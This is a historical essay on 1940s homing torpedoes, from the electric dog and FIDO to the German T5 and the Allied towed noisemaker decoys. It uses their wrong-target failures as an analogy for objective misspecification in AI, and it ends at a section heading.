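# Early homing weapons and the wrong targets they chased

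## How a homing weapon finds its target

A homing weapon is a torpedo, missile or bomb that steers itself after launch by a signal it senses, such as the noise of a ship's propellers, the heat of a jet engine or the echo of a radar pulse. The seeker is the part that picks up the signal and finds its direction. Navies wanted such weapons because an ordinary torpedo runs on the course its crew has set, and over a long distance a small error in aim makes it miss. A homing torpedo only has to pass close enough to a ship for the seeker to pick up the ship's noise. The naval analysis *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo* explains that homing in effect makes the target larger and rounder than the ship's hull.

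A homing weapon steers toward a signal that usually comes from its target, but if the signal comes from something else, the weapon steers for that instead. Since the 1940s, homing weapons have turned toward decoys, the sun, echoes from the sea, and ships and aircraft on their own side. AI safety researchers worry about a similar fault in software, where a system pursues the goal its designers wrote down instead of the one they meant. How similar the two cases are depends a good deal on how the weapons worked.

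### The electric dog

The steering principle is older than the electronics that made it useful at sea. In March 1912 the American inventor John Hays Hammond Jr. sent Benjamin Miessner, an engineer who worked for him, a rough sketch of a wheeled machine that would follow a light. Hammond had been reading the biologist Jacques Loeb on why moths fly into flames. Miessner and a mechanic named Joseph Broich built the machine that year, and newspapers called it the "electric dog". Most of this comes from Miessner's 1964 memoir, *On the Early History of Radio Guidance*. Miessner wrote it after Hammond co-wrote a history of the same work that left Miessner out, so he is not a neutral source, but he credits Hammond with the original idea.

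Miessner's *Radiodynamics* (1916) describes a box about three feet long, on three wheels, with two lenses at the front that looked like large eyes. A cell of selenium, a material that conducts electricity better in the light than in the dark, sat behind each lens. Light from a lamp on either cell started the motor. Light on only one cell also swivelled the rear wheel, so that the box turned to bring the other cell into the light. Once both cells were equally lit, the box ran straight at the lamp at about three feet per second. If someone carried the lamp around the room, the box followed.

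The machine senses the signal on two sides, compares the readings, steers to even them out, and then senses again. Each turn changes the light that falls on the cells, so sensing again lets the machine keep correcting its course. Nobody has to work out in advance where the lamp is or where it will go next.

Hammond's laboratory was developing a radio-controlled torpedo, and the loop could turn an enemy's defence against it. A ship that swept the torpedo with a searchlight, hoping to interfere with its control, would draw the torpedo in. But the operator on shore was using a searchlight too, and selenium responds to any lamp. The remedy in *Radiodynamics* was a gyroscope, a spinning wheel that holds its direction, which kept the cells facing out to sea however the torpedo turned. So the risk of a weapon homing on its own side came up before anyone had a homing weapon to fire. Although anyone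 with a lamp could have tricked the electric dog, Miessner ended the book by predicting that it would become a real weapon, "without the human element so often susceptible to trickery".

### From light to sound

Sound travels much farther than light in seawater. Miessner suggested that a torpedo with two underwater microphones could follow the pounding of a battleship's engines, and reported that a Captain Leon of the Swedish navy had already applied the principle to torpedoes, using the sound from a ship's hull instead of the lamp. Serious development had to wait for better electronics. The German Navy's programme dates to the mid-1930s and the Royal Navy's to the late 1930s, according to Frederick Milford in the Naval Submarine League's *WWII Development of Homing Torpedoes 1940-1946*. The German work stalled from 1939 to 1942 because planners expected a short war and gave it low priority.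 The British did not follow up their own results but passed them to the United States Navy.

The American programme began in December 1941. German submarines had been sinking more than 170,000 tons of Allied shipping a month, and aircraft were proving bad at sinking the submarines. The Navy asked the National Defense Research Committee, a body of civilian scientists that ran much of the country's weapons research, whether an aircraft could drop a small torpedo that would steer itself to a submerged submarine. Milford lists the requirements set at two meetings in the project's first two weeks. The weapon had to fit an existing bomb rack, survive a drop from 200 to 300 feet, run on a battery at 12 knots for 5 to 15 minutes and carry 100 pounds of explosive. Its guidance was to be "acoustic homing with greatest possible range". None of the requirements mentioned a submarine, so on paper the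 weapon only had to home on sound.

Teams at Bell Telephone Laboratories and the Harvard Underwater Sound Laboratory each developed a version and shared what they learned. The result was the Mark 24, which the Navy called a mine to keep its nature secret, though nearly everyone else called it FIDO.

### FIDO's steering loop

FIDO carried four hydrophones, or underwater microphones, around the middle of its body, on the left, right, top and bottom. They picked up mostly propeller noise. A fast-turning propeller creates small bubbles in the water that collapse noisily, an effect called cavitation.

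A single hydrophone of this kind gives little idea of where a sound comes from. The torpedo's own body solved that problem. When the source lay to the left, the body stood between it and the right-hand hydrophone, much as a house keeps the sun off its far wall. The right-hand hydrophone was in acoustic shadow and its signal was weaker. The circuit amplified the two signals, turned each into a voltage and subtracted one from the other. The rudder then moved toward the stronger side, and it moved further when the difference was larger. As a formula, with *L* and *R* for the strength of the left and right signals and *k* for a fixed number that sets how sharply the torpedo turns:

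rudder angle to the left = *k* × (*L* − *R*)

As an invented example, suppose a submarine lies to the left, giving a left signal of strength 5 and a right signal of 3. The difference, left minus right, is 2, so the rudder swings left. As the nose comes round, the right-hand hydrophone moves out of the torpedo's acoustic shadow, and the signals change to 4.5 and 3.5. The difference is now 1, and the rudder eases. When both signals reach 4, the difference is zero, the rudder is straight, and the torpedo is pointing at the noise. If the submarine then moves to the right, the right-hand signal grows, the difference turns negative, and the rudder swings right. *Early 'Smart Bombs' At Bell Labs*, an article from the Arizona technology museum SMECC, similarly describes the rudder as turning in whichever direction would make the two signals equal.

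The two signals are also equal when the source is directly behind, so in principle the torpedo could run straight away from its target, though not for long. The slightest wobble makes one side a little louder, and the rudder turns the torpedo toward that side until the noise is ahead. From then on, the steering corrects any drift to either side.

The top and bottom hydrophones controlled the diving rudder in the same way, with help from a depth gauge and a pendulum that measured the torpedo's tilt. After entering the water, FIDO circled at a set depth until it detected a strong enough sound. It then followed the sound up or down, but if it came within about 40 feet of the surface, the depth gauge took over again to protect surface ships.

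Milford notes that Harvard's analysis and experiments found that a much cruder control than the proportional rudder, with the rudder hard over to one side or the other, would have performed equally well. The circuit would then need to register only which side was louder, and the size of the difference would hardly matter.

The harder problem was noise from the torpedo itself, because its motor and propeller were always the nearest source. A homing torpedo had to be quiet enough for its hydrophones to pick up anything else, which in the 1940s required an electric motor and a low speed. Tom Pelick, an engineer who worked on later American torpedoes, writes in a Naval Submarine League article that engineers also tried to put FIDO's homing system in the Mark 16, a larger torpedo with a hydrogen peroxide engine, but the engine was too loud.

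### What the circuit left out

The circuit represents only two pairs of signals, the difference within each pair, the positions of two rudders, and the weapon's depth and tilt. It has no quantity for the source's size, shape or nationality, or for whether the source is a vessel at all. Although the Navy wanted a weapon that would sink enemy submarines, the laboratories built one that turned toward the louder side without identifying the source.

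The propeller noise is what this history will call a proxy signal: a measurable signal that a weapon follows in place of the target its designers meant. The distance between the two instructions, "sink the enemy submarine" and "turn toward the louder side", is an example of objective misspecification, which is a gap between what a system is built to pursue and what its designers want. The term comes from work on artificial intelligence, and nobody at Bell or Harvard would have used it. (Whether a torpedo pursues anything, in the ordinary sense of the word, is a separate question, and one that a paper on purpose by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow took up in 1943, the year FIDO went to sea.)

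The definition does not require anyone to have made a mistake. The engineers knew that a hydrophone detects noise and that submarines are not the only noisy things in the sea, but they had little choice. According to Milford, engineers have reviewed the possible signals for a homing torpedo many times, and each time have found that sound is the best option and possibly the only practical one.

FIDO's homing circuit turned the torpedo toward the louder side but could not distinguish an enemy submarine from other sources of noise. This limitation did not have to cause harm, because an aircrew first found a submarine, judged it to be hostile and dropped the torpedo close by. If no other vessel was near, the loudest thing within range and below 40 feet was very probably that submarine, so turning toward the louder side would do what the Navy wanted.

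Without those conditions, the same circuit can steer a torpedo toward the wrong target. Pelick describes a test in which Harvard's engineers fired an early prototype that immediately turned toward a distant fishing boat and was lost. After the war, a fisherman found it on the bottom with its homing system still working. The story comes from the engineers' own reports and may have been embellished slightly, but it fairly illustrates the problem, since the torpedo had turned toward a propeller without any part failing.

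### Passive and active homing

FIDO is an example of passive homing, in which the weapon steers by energy that the target gives off, such as noise or heat. All the acoustic weapons that the United States used in the war were of this type. E. W. Jolie wrote in his 1978 history for the Navy, *A Brief History of US Navy Torpedo Development*, that they "listened for a sound and then indiscriminately attacked the source". According to Jolie, they had trouble with quiet targets, such as slow ships, submarines resting on the bottom, and submarines deep enough for water pressure to suppress cavitation. They also had trouble with ships that trailed a stream of bubbles or a noise-making machine.

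In active homing, the weapon sends out a pulse and steers by the echo, so it can find a silent target. The General Electric Company began studying the idea in 1941. In February 1944 the Mark 32, an experimental torpedo with the same body as FIDO, made a successful run steering by its own echoes. It came too late for the war, as the company's supplier had finished about ten when the fighting ended.

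An active homing torpedo does not depend on the target's noise, but it still follows a proxy signal. It steers toward whatever returns an echo, much as FIDO steered toward whatever made a noise. The sea's surface, the bottom and irregularities in the water between them all return echoes. Milford describes these stray echoes as, in effect, false targets that an active torpedo would often home on unless its designers took special measures. A passive torpedo does not have this problem because it sends out no pulse.

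### Four kinds of wrong target

The wrong targets in this history fall into four groups. Decoys are objects made to give a more attractive signal than the real target, such as a noise machine towed behind a ship. Natural sources include the sun, which gives off heat, and the seabed, which returns echoes. The third group is the launcher, the submarine, ship or aircraft that fired the weapon. It is often the nearest strong source at the moment of firing, and its propellers or engines give a seeker much the same signal as the enemy's. The last group is friendly and neutral parties, including escorts, merchant ships and the fishing boat off the American coast.

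Decoys differ from the other wrong targets because an enemy who has learned which signal a weapon follows can keep building better imitations of it for as long as the weapon is in use. The sun does not change when an engineer improves a seeker, and a friendly escort has every reason to cooperate.

### FIDO's record

The proxy still served the Navy well, and the weapon was ready quickly. *Mine Mark 24* (Gardner, 1974), a summary of Bell's experimental work, records that the laboratory received its instructions on 24 December 1941. Bell made its first successful run under both horizontal and vertical sound control off the Connecticut coast on 22 July 1942 and completed its experimental model on 20 October. Bell alone made 192 test runs in the water that year. Western Electric, the manufacturer, delivered the first production torpedo in March 1943 and had delivered 500 by May.

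Milford counts 17 months from the first concept to the first submarine sunk, U-640, which a Navy flying boat attacked on 14 May 1943. *A Brief History of US Navy Torpedo Development* starts the project in 1940 and puts the first sinking in July 1943, the month when Gardner says the weapon entered service. Bell's instructions of December 1941 support Milford's later start. Historians still disagree about which boat was sunk first, but the other candidates are also from May 1943, so 17 months seems about right.

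By the end of the war Allied forces had launched about 340 FIDOs, 204 of them against submarines. *A Brief History of US Navy Torpedo Development* gives the results of those 204 beside the figures for American crews alone, who had better opportunities to train with the weapon:

| | Attacks on submarines | Sunk | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Allied forces | 204 | 37 (18%) | 18 (9%) |
| American forces | 142 | 31 (22%) | 15 (10%) |

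Depth charges dropped from aircraft sank 9.5 percent of the submarines they were used against. Jolie compares that figure with FIDO's 22 percent for American crews, which overstates FIDO's advantage somewhat because those crews had the most practice. FIDO's rate for all Allied forces is a fairer comparison, and it is still nearly double the depth-charge rate. Even this comparison is rough, because nobody assigned the two weapons to attacks at random. The Navy was convinced of FIDO's effectiveness and cut its order from 10,000 to 4,000 because each one did so much. The submarines that FIDO damaged also matter. Pelick explains that its charge was small and that its designers meant it to cripple a submarine and force it to the surface, where aircraft and ships could finish it off.

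The other 149 launches against submarines caused no sinking or damage, and the totals don't show why. A torpedo may have entered the water too far from its target, the submarine may have slowed down and gone quiet, or the hydrophones may have picked up something else. The launches can't all be assumed to be cases of a wrong target.

Secrecy also helped FIDO. According to SMECC, the Germans did not learn until the end of the war what had been sinking their submarines. If that is right, a U-boat commander under air attack had no reason to slow the propellers or release a decoy.

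## The German acoustic torpedo and the towed noisemaker

The German Navy guarded its own homing torpedo just as closely, but with less success. Like FIDO, the T5 followed propeller noise, but its targets were ships. U-boats first used it in September 1943. *Armament (Torpedoes and Anti-aircraft Guns)*, a history by American naval codebreakers, lists the precautions. Crews learned of the torpedo only shortly before the first operation, commanders reported target speeds in code words, and U-boats bound for the Far East had orders to sink their T5s and keep them secret from Japan, Germany's ally. These precautions failed because Allied radio intelligence had found out what the torpedo was before any U-boat fired one in battle. By then, engineers in Britain and the United States were developing a countermeasure, a towed device that made more noise than the ship.

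The T5 torpedo was known to the Germans as *Zaunkönig*, or wren, and to the Allies as the Gnat, from "German Naval Acoustic Torpedo". An earlier model, the T4, ran at 20 knots, and NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, describes it as a weapon against merchant ships. The T5 ran at 24.5 knots for about 6,000 yards, and its main targets were escorts, the small warships that guarded convoys and hunted U-boats.

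The choice of escorts as targets surprised the Allies. Escorts had never been a major target for U-boats because they were small, fast and agile, and showed only a narrow bow when charging. *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, a chapter of an American report on the war against submarines, points out that homing cancelled all these advantages. Ships make more noise at high speed, so speed made an escort easier to find, and a shot at the bow was possibly better than one at the side. Allied engineers had also doubted that anyone could make a torpedo quiet enough to listen at 20 knots.

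### How the T5 steered

Unlike FIDO, the T5 ran at a set depth and only had to steer left and right. In the version the Allies later captured, two hydrophones sat in a liquid-filled plastic nose, each inside a rubber horn that pointed it 30 degrees to one side of straight ahead. They responded best to sound too high-pitched for humans to hear. NavWeaps gives 24.5 kilohertz, matching the propellers of an escort at 10 to 18 knots, while American engineers measured 27.5 kilohertz on a captured torpedo.

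One amplifier served both hydrophones and switched between them 108 times a second. If the two signals were equal, the output was steady. If one was stronger, the output rose and fell with the switching, and the timing of the rise showed which side was louder.

Engineers measure such differences in decibels, a ratio scale on which 6 decibels means about twice the sound pressure, 12 about four times, and 20 ten times. When one of the T5's two signals was 2 or 3 decibels (about 25 to 40 percent) stronger than the other, the rudder went hard over toward the stronger side. Unlike FIDO's proportional rudder, it stayed hard over until the noise had crossed the bow and the other side became louder. The torpedo therefore approached a ship in a slight zigzag.

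Before firing, the U-boat's crew also chose between two settings for what the torpedo would do when the difference disappeared. For a shot from ahead of the target, they chose the one that kept the rudder over, so that a torpedo that had just missed the ship's stern would keep circling until its hydrophones picked up the propellers again. For a shot from behind, they chose the one that returned the torpedo to its original course after a few seconds without a difference. Otherwise, a chance burst of noise could start the torpedo circling too early, and it would never catch up with a ship that was moving away.

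### The pursuit curve

To design a decoy, the Allies had to predict where a torpedo would go with two or more noises in the water. The American analysts began with the case of a single noise. If the source stays still, the torpedo runs straight to it. But a ship keeps moving as the torpedo approaches, so a torpedo that always points at the propellers has to keep turning, and its path curves round behind the ship.

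The curve is easiest to draw as if the ship stood still and the torpedo moved around it. Let *r* be the torpedo's distance from the noise source and *θ* its bearing, measured from the direction in which the source is heading, so that 0 degrees is dead ahead, 90 degrees is abeam (directly to one side) and 180 degrees is dead astern. Let *V* be the torpedo's speed and *k* the source's speed divided by the torpedo's. The distance shrinks at the rate *V*(1 + *k* cos *θ*), because the source's own motion helps to close the gap when the torpedo is ahead and opens it again when the torpedo is behind. Meanwhile the source moves past, and the bearing grows at the rate *Vk* sin *θ* / *r*. Dividing one rate by the other removes time from the problem, and integrating gives the curve:

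*r* = *y* × [cot(*θ*/2)]^(1/*k*) / sin *θ*

Here *y* is the torpedo's distance from the source at the moment when it is abeam.

Take a 12-knot ship and a 24-knot torpedo, so that *k* is 0.5 and the exponent 1/*k* is 2. Suppose that the torpedo passes abeam at 100 yards. At a bearing of 60 degrees, cot 30° is 1.732, its square is 3, and dividing by sin 60° (0.866) gives 3.46, so the torpedo is 346 yards away. Other bearings work the same way:

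| Bearing from the ship's heading | Distance from the propellers |
|---|---|
| 30° | 2,786 yards |
| 45° | 824 yards |
| 60° | 346 yards |
| 90° (abeam) | 100 yards |
| 120° | 38 yards |
| 150° | 14 yards |

The torpedo covers more than 2,400 yards of the approach while its bearing changes by only 30 degrees. Most of the turning comes in the last hundred yards, and a real torpedo can't turn that fast. For it to stay on the curve, *r* must stay at or above *kR* sin *θ*, where *R* is the radius of its tightest turn. The captured T5s had a turning radius of 80 yards. In the example, the torpedo reaches this limit at a bearing of about 125 degrees and a distance of about 33 yards from the propellers, then swings wide behind the ship.

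The analysts expected most torpedoes approaching from ahead to miss on the first pass, unless the hull was in the way. They expected a torpedo that missed to circle, come up from behind, and hit by the third pass at the latest, usually near the stern.

### Slowing down and outrunning

The simplest defence was to make less noise. A ship is quieter at 7 knots than at 15, and a homing torpedo has to come about five times closer to detect it. But a slow ship is an easy target for ordinary torpedoes, which U-boats also carried. Engineers also tried to muffle propellers with a screen of bubbles, which at best halved the homing range.

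A ship could also go faster than the torpedo. In the formula, *k* is then greater than 1, and the distance between them shrinks for a while, then grows without limit as the torpedo drops astern. If the speeds are equal, the torpedo never reaches the ship and ends up following at half the distance it was from the ship when abeam. Designers could not simply make the torpedo faster, because of its own noise.

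The Allies first thought a ship had to make 20 knots to be safe from the torpedo, then raised the figure to 25, then found that 20 had been right. The torpedo ran at 24.5 knots, but in American test runs against a ship with no decoy, its zigzag cut its speed along its course to about 19.5 knots. A ship making 20 knots or more was therefore safe from every shot except one from almost dead ahead. Many ships could not go that fast, and rumours of a 30-knot version worried the crews of faster ships.

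An escort that detected a U-boat at long range could try a "step-aside", a sharp change of course to stay outside the torpedo's listening range. This made it harder to close in and attack, and it depended on knowing that range. *German U-boat Torpedoes and Mines*, a chapter of the Admiralty's *Interrogation of U-Boat Survivors* (1944), put the range at about 300 yards for an escort doing 15 knots. In one of the American runs, however, a T5 turned toward a 16-knot ship from about 1,500 yards. That run may have been a fluke, but another showed a range of more than 600 yards, and the analysts judged stepping aside extremely risky.

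### A louder noise astern

The decoy began as minesweeping gear. Some German mines exploded when they detected a ship's noise, and navies cleared them by towing two steel bars clamped side by side with a small gap. Water rushing between the bars knocked them together, making a noise much louder than a ship's at every frequency above 1 kilohertz. The British and American navies began adapting the bars to work when towed at an escort's speed.

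Suppose a ship tows a noisemaker 200 yards behind its propellers, and the noisemaker is 12 decibels louder than the ship, which means four times the sound pressure at the same distance. Suppose also that sound pressure is inversely proportional to distance and the torpedo's hydrophones are equally sensitive in all directions. At a point on the tow line *d* yards behind the propellers, the ship's noise has strength 1/*d* and the noisemaker's has strength 4/(200 − *d*). These are equal when 200 − *d* = 4*d*, or *d* = 40 yards. At any point further back along the line, the noisemaker is louder than the ship.

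The analysts' own figure was about 50 yards. The two figures agree better than they seem to, because 40 yards is the shortest reach of the circle within which the ship is louder. The circle extends about 52 yards to either side of the propellers and 67 yards ahead of them.

A loud noisemaker also attracted torpedoes from much further away than the ship did. The analysts calculated that a noisemaker 12 decibels louder than the ship would turn a torpedo from a mile or more away, so it drew in some that would otherwise have run past without detecting the ship. The ship's safety then depended on keeping the torpedo at the noisemaker.

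The British version was Foxer. It had two noisemakers, each 20 decibels louder than a ship, and two diverters with rudders, which pulled the noisemakers out to either side of the wake. It lasted about 25 hours at 12 knots. The American version, FXR, had one noisemaker on a single cable and was in production by July 1943.

The Canadian noisemaker was called CAT, for Canadian Anti-Acoustic Torpedo gear. *Canadian Innovations in Naval Acoustics from World War II to 1967* (Tollefsen, 2018) describes how three men at the naval laboratory in Halifax designed it on the evening they learned that German torpedoes were homing in on propeller noise. They replaced the six-foot minesweeping pipes with 30-inch steel rods and built the rest from scraps and bolts they found around the laboratory. Olga Mounsey drew up proper plans the next day, and within 17 days dockyards were fitting CAT to ships.

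Sailors seem to have preferred CAT to Foxer. A Canadian engineer, A. G. W. Lamont, wrote that Foxer was "cumbersome to stream or to pick up" and "regarded unhappily at sea", according to Legion Magazine's *GNATs versus CATs*. John Dyke, who designed a later model of CAT, recalled that some of the original devices took four or five men to throw overboard. His model weighed 36 kilograms, and one man could throw it overboard.

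The United States Navy eventually replaced its early FXR with a noisemaker that also used 30-inch pipes. Tollefsen reports that it copied CAT, down to the oversized bolts in the Canadian drawing. The detail about the bolts comes from John Longard, one of CAT's three designers. The American account says only that the new model came from "much trial and error" and compared favourably with CAT, but independent designers would be unlikely to choose the same oversized bolts.

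The Americans considered other noise sources, including machine-gun fire into the water and a string of small explosive charges. They discouraged any source that gave fewer than about 20 bursts a second. A torpedo's circuits would smooth out short, widely spaced bangs, because its designers needed to keep stray peaks of background noise from moving the rudder. A ship's steady noise could then have more effect on the torpedo than the bangs, even if the bangs were much louder.

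### One noisemaker or two

Towing two noisemakers was far more awkward than towing one, and the Allies didn't know whether a ship needed the second. That depended on whether the torpedo's hydrophones could pick up sound from behind. A torpedo that reaches a noisemaker from behind will probably pass over it, which leaves the noisemaker behind the torpedo and the ship straight ahead. If the hydrophones still pick up the noisemaker, which is nearer and louder than the ship, the torpedo circles back to it. Otherwise, it goes on to the ship.

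The British had information by May 1943 suggesting that the torpedo might be deaf astern, which would help to shut out the noise of its own propellers. They decided on two noisemakers about 100 yards apart. As the torpedo left one behind, the other would be off to its side, where the hydrophones could still pick it up. The Americans had assumed, without stating it, that the torpedo listened equally well all round, and they concluded that one was enough. That summer, prisoners of war told interrogators that the hydrophones lay along the torpedo's sides, which seemed to confirm the American view. The statement was false. (Prisoners also said that the weapon was meant mainly for escorts, which was true.)

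After the first T5 attacks in September, the American analysts worked through the possibilities more carefully. They drew the pursuit curves on template sheets, one for each speed ratio. Transparent templates showed how strongly each side of the torpedo would respond to a sound from any position. For each point on the torpedo's path, an analyst read off the signals from the ship and the noisemaker, combined them, worked out which way the rudder would turn, and moved the torpedo along.

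In one of the analysts' examples, a weak source is on the right and a source 10 decibels louder is on the left. On an arbitrary scale, the weak source gives −12 decibels in the left channel and 2 in the right. The louder source gives 8 in the left and −3 in the right. Signals from separate sources combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the left channel totals about 8 decibels and the right about 3. The analysts thought a difference of 3 decibels was needed to move the rudder. The difference here is about 5, so the torpedo turns left, toward the louder source.

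The result for a single noisemaker depended on what the analysts assumed about sensitivity astern:

| Assumed sensitivity astern | Can one noisemaker hold the torpedo? |
|---|---|
| The same as ahead | Yes |
| Falling smoothly to zero only at dead astern | Yes, if it is at least 10 decibels louder than the ship, sometimes with help from the wake muffling the ship |
| 30 decibels weaker over a wide arc | Yes, if it is 12 decibels louder and about 190 yards astern |
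| None over a wide arc | No, however loud it is |

The analysts thought it most realistic to assume that the torpedo's hydrophones were less sensitive astern, because it is difficult to make hydrophones completely insensitive in one direction. They agreed that two noisemakers gave more certain protection. But the British were having great trouble making and handling the noisemakers, and most of the evidence suggested that one would be enough. The United States issued the single FXR and told its analysts to check every new piece of evidence against that decision.

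They also found two ways for a torpedo to hit the ship on its way to the noisemaker. If the U-boat fired from almost dead ahead, within about 3 degrees of the bow, the torpedo's path to the noisemaker ran through the ship. If it fired from about 10 to 20 degrees off the bow, the torpedo might pass close enough to the propellers to home on them instead. A louder noisemaker removed the second danger but not the first. Captains had instructions to keep any U-boat more than 20 degrees off the bow.

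In mid-October a prisoner whose U-boat had carried T4s gave a description that appears to have been accurate. The T4's nose held two forward-facing hydrophones, which contradicted the summer's story. Engineers built a copy from this description and measured it. By January 1944 they had a complete sensitivity pattern, which stayed within 28 decibels of its maximum at every angle. This favored the use of a single noisemaker. But for sounds more than 60 degrees off the bow, the copy's left and right signals crossed almost at random, so a real torpedo built that way could have turned in the wrong direction. Other informants were less useful, and one claimed that the Germans had packed the torpedo with guncotton to keep noise out.

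The Admiralty still held the opposite view in June 1944. *German U-boat Torpedoes and Mines* calls the details of the acoustic control "uncertain" and places its frequency somewhere between 1 and 50 kilohertz, but gives reasons to think that two decoys gave much better protection than one.

### The torpedoes from U-505

That same month, an American task group captured the submarine U-505 off West Africa. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Defeating the Sharks* dates the capture to 4 June, though the American analysts wrote 5 June. U-505 had loaded five T5s for the patrol, according to the command's *Close Quarters Antisubmarine Warfare (Part 3)*, and at least two were still on board, so engineers could now measure the torpedo itself.

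Some of the findings were reassuring. The T5 detected sound at a much higher frequency than anyone had thought, and a ship's noise falls off faster with frequency than a noisemaker's. At 27.5 kilohertz, the newest American model, FXR Mark 4, was about 30 decibels louder than a destroyer escort. The torpedo's two hydrophones also gave clearly different signals over a wide range of angles ahead and to the side, so the ship had little chance of pulling a torpedo off its path to the noisemaker.

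The measurements of sensitivity astern arrived in August and were worse than expected. The torpedo's response to sound from directly behind was 42 decibels below its maximum, and a difference of only 2 decibels seemed to be enough to move the rudder. A torpedo that passed over even a Mark 4 might therefore go on to hit the ship. The analysts would have recommended a longer cable, but they expected to test the torpedoes in the water very soon.

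The amplifier switched between the hydrophones 108 times a second, and the pipes of the Mark 4 struck each other between 90 and 115 times a second. They also worried, therefore, that the pipes might accidentally produce what the circuit was built to detect, a signal that rose and fell in time with the switching. Nobody could calculate what the torpedo would do.

### Twenty runs and a wide weave

In October 1944 the Americans observed in detail 20 runs in which working T5s homed on sound. They arranged most of the runs to favour the torpedo, using the setting for shots from behind and an initial course parallel to the ship's, so that a torpedo that lost the noisemaker would straighten out toward the ship.

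The FXR Mark 4 and the older Mark 2 both gave good protection, except on one run when the Mark 2's noise was erratic. No torpedo passed directly over a noisemaker, a situation analysts had argued about for more than a year. The torpedoes weaved widely as they approached, often turning broadside to the noisemaker before the rudder reversed. When the ship was making 15 knots or more, the torpedo swung back and forth behind the noisemaker and never overtook it. Against slower ships it sometimes circled in front, but always at an angle that kept it homing on the noisemaker. How often the pipes struck made no visible difference.

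The weave's one drawback was that a torpedo swinging widely past a ship can run into it. A shot from 11 degrees off the bow hit the ship, while three from about 20 degrees missed by 100 feet or more. The old rule about keeping U-boats more than 20 degrees off the bow was therefore still sound, although the danger behind it had turned out not to exist.

The same torpedoes weaved only slightly when they chased a ship without a noisemaker. Nobody could explain the difference until after the war, when engineers finished a long study of the T5's electronics and traced it to how sharply the sound peaked. A ship makes a fairly even roar, with peaks about five times the average level, while pipes banging together produce peaks about ten times the average.

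The circuit moved the rudder when ship noise differed by 2 or 3 decibels between the hydrophones, but loud pipe noise raised the necessary difference to more than 12 decibels, which no sound could produce from any direction. Between about 800 and 30 yards from a Mark 4 towed at 15 knots, a torpedo pointing roughly toward the noisemaker could not reverse its rudder. It kept turning until the noisemaker was far off to one side, where the hydrophones were less sensitive. The weaker signal lowered the necessary difference, and the rudder reversed. The torpedo then swung just as far the other way.

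A single noisemaker was enough, as the Americans had thought, but for a reason they had not considered. They had started from a wrong assumption about the hydrophones, and a false statement by prisoners had supported their reasoning. If they had used the true sensitivity pattern and assumed no weave, their analysis would have led them to recommend a longer tow as a margin of safety.

The result also complicates the idea of a proxy signal. The T5 generally turned toward the louder side near a ship, but near a pair of clashing pipes the same circuit often kept turning it away from the louder side. The circuit compared loudness properly only for the kind of noise that propellers make. An engineer could not have learned this from knowing the torpedo's purpose, or even which signal it followed.

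All 20 runs used round-nosed T5s. Another version had a flat nose and a different amplifier, and the Allies recovered only parts of it, in France. In December 1944 the British approved a Foxer with a single noisemaker. They towed theirs at 400 yards instead of 200 because no one could explain the weave, and a torpedo with the other amplifier might not weave.

### What the noisemaker cost

Escorts had to give up a good deal to tow a noisemaker, so the T5 was not necessarily a poor weapon, even though a device made from a few scraps and bolts could divert it.

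An escort's main job was to find U-boats by sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and listens for echoes, and a noisemaker close astern interfered with that. The U-boat could also hear the noise on its hydrophones, which gave it early warning that an escort was coming. The German submarine command's war diary, *F.d.U./B.d.U.'S War Log*, records in June 1944 that U-214 had met several steamers and two destroyers with "noise boxes". The cable limited how sharply the ship could turn, and the equipment limited its speed. FXR Mark 2 worked only between 12 and 19 knots. The Mark 4 worked between 8 and 25, but it was so loud that the Navy began work on a quieter model that would interfere less with sonar. It never found a satisfactory design. The crew could turn Dyke's version of CAT on and off, which partly solved the problem.

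Engineers looked for a less troublesome alternative to the towed noisemaker. A ship could fire small noisemakers into the water and leave them behind, but it would need a new one at least every 90 seconds for as long as a torpedo might be coming. This was practical only when a U-boat was known to be close, because no detector existed that could warn of an approaching torpedo. Engineers also tried using nets, explosive streamers and magnetic fields to set off a torpedo before it reached the ship, partly because crews wanted some sign that the decoy had worked. These devices were fragile and hard to handle, and the navies never issued them.

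Crews occasionally saw what looked like proof that the decoy worked. Legion Magazine quotes Martin McGregor, a telegraphist on another Canadian ship, who remembered seeing a torpedo's trail lead to the CAT gear of HMCS *Waskesiu* in April 1944 and end in an explosion. The T5 was electric and left no visible trail, so either McGregor misremembered the trail or this was a different kind of torpedo.

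Ships faced these drawbacks whether or not a U-boat fired a torpedo. In July 1944 the Royal Australian Navy (1944) announced that escorts around New Guinea would receive FXR, in case Japanese submarines had the T5. The German command had agreed only in June to let the Japanese at Penang look at one, and had forbidden them to see the instructions.

The noisemaker also limited when U-boats could fire. After the war, the American analysts heard that German commanders had orders not to fire a T5 at a ship towing a noisemaker unless the U-boat was almost directly behind the ship. If commanders obeyed, the decoy prevented many attacks without having to divert a torpedo.

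### The T11 and Fanfare

By the second half of 1944, intercepted German messages showed that the T5 was becoming less effective. *Armament (Torpedoes and Anti-aircraft Guns)* attributes this to the noisemakers and to generally harder conditions for U-boats, without separating their effects. Germany responded with the T11, or Zaunkönig 2, which had the same speed and range as the T5. NavWeaps describes it as "less influenced by Foxer", but Germany surrendered before the T11 saw action, so it is unknown how much less.

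The next American decoy, the post-war Fanfare, addressed some of the old one's drawbacks and the prospect of more discriminating torpedoes. *FXR to Nixie* (2019), a history by an amateur researcher who warns that the available information is scarce and often contradictory, says its designers replaced the clashing pipes, which beat themselves to pieces within hours, with an electric noisemaker inside a streamlined body. The pipes had produced noise at all frequencies and relied on being louder than the ship. Fanfare imitated the sound of the ship's propellers, so a torpedo designer could no longer defeat the decoy just by designing the circuit to reject the clatter of steel pipes.

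## How each side counted hits it could not see

Neither side could see where most T5s ended up, so the Germans counted the explosions they heard and the Allies counted damaged ships. A U-boat's crew usually had to dive as soon as they fired, because the torpedo became live after only 400 metres and might come back at them. After that they could only listen. An escort's crew rarely knew that anyone had fired a T5 unless it hit them or exploded nearby.

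An explosion was a poor sign of a hit. The T5's magnetic pistol could set off the charge under a ship without contact, and the German command expected some of these pistols to go off by themselves. Several Allied ships had reported explosions in their wakes, which American analysts blamed on a faulty pistol. A U-boat crew might also hear a torpedo exploding at the end of its run, or depth charges dropped by the escorts hunting them. In January 1944 the crew of U-271 reported that a T5 had hit a destroyer 11 minutes after firing, though they had no chance to observe the hit. A T5 covered its full range in a little over seven minutes, so they had very probably heard something else.

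### The battle for ONS 18 and ON 202

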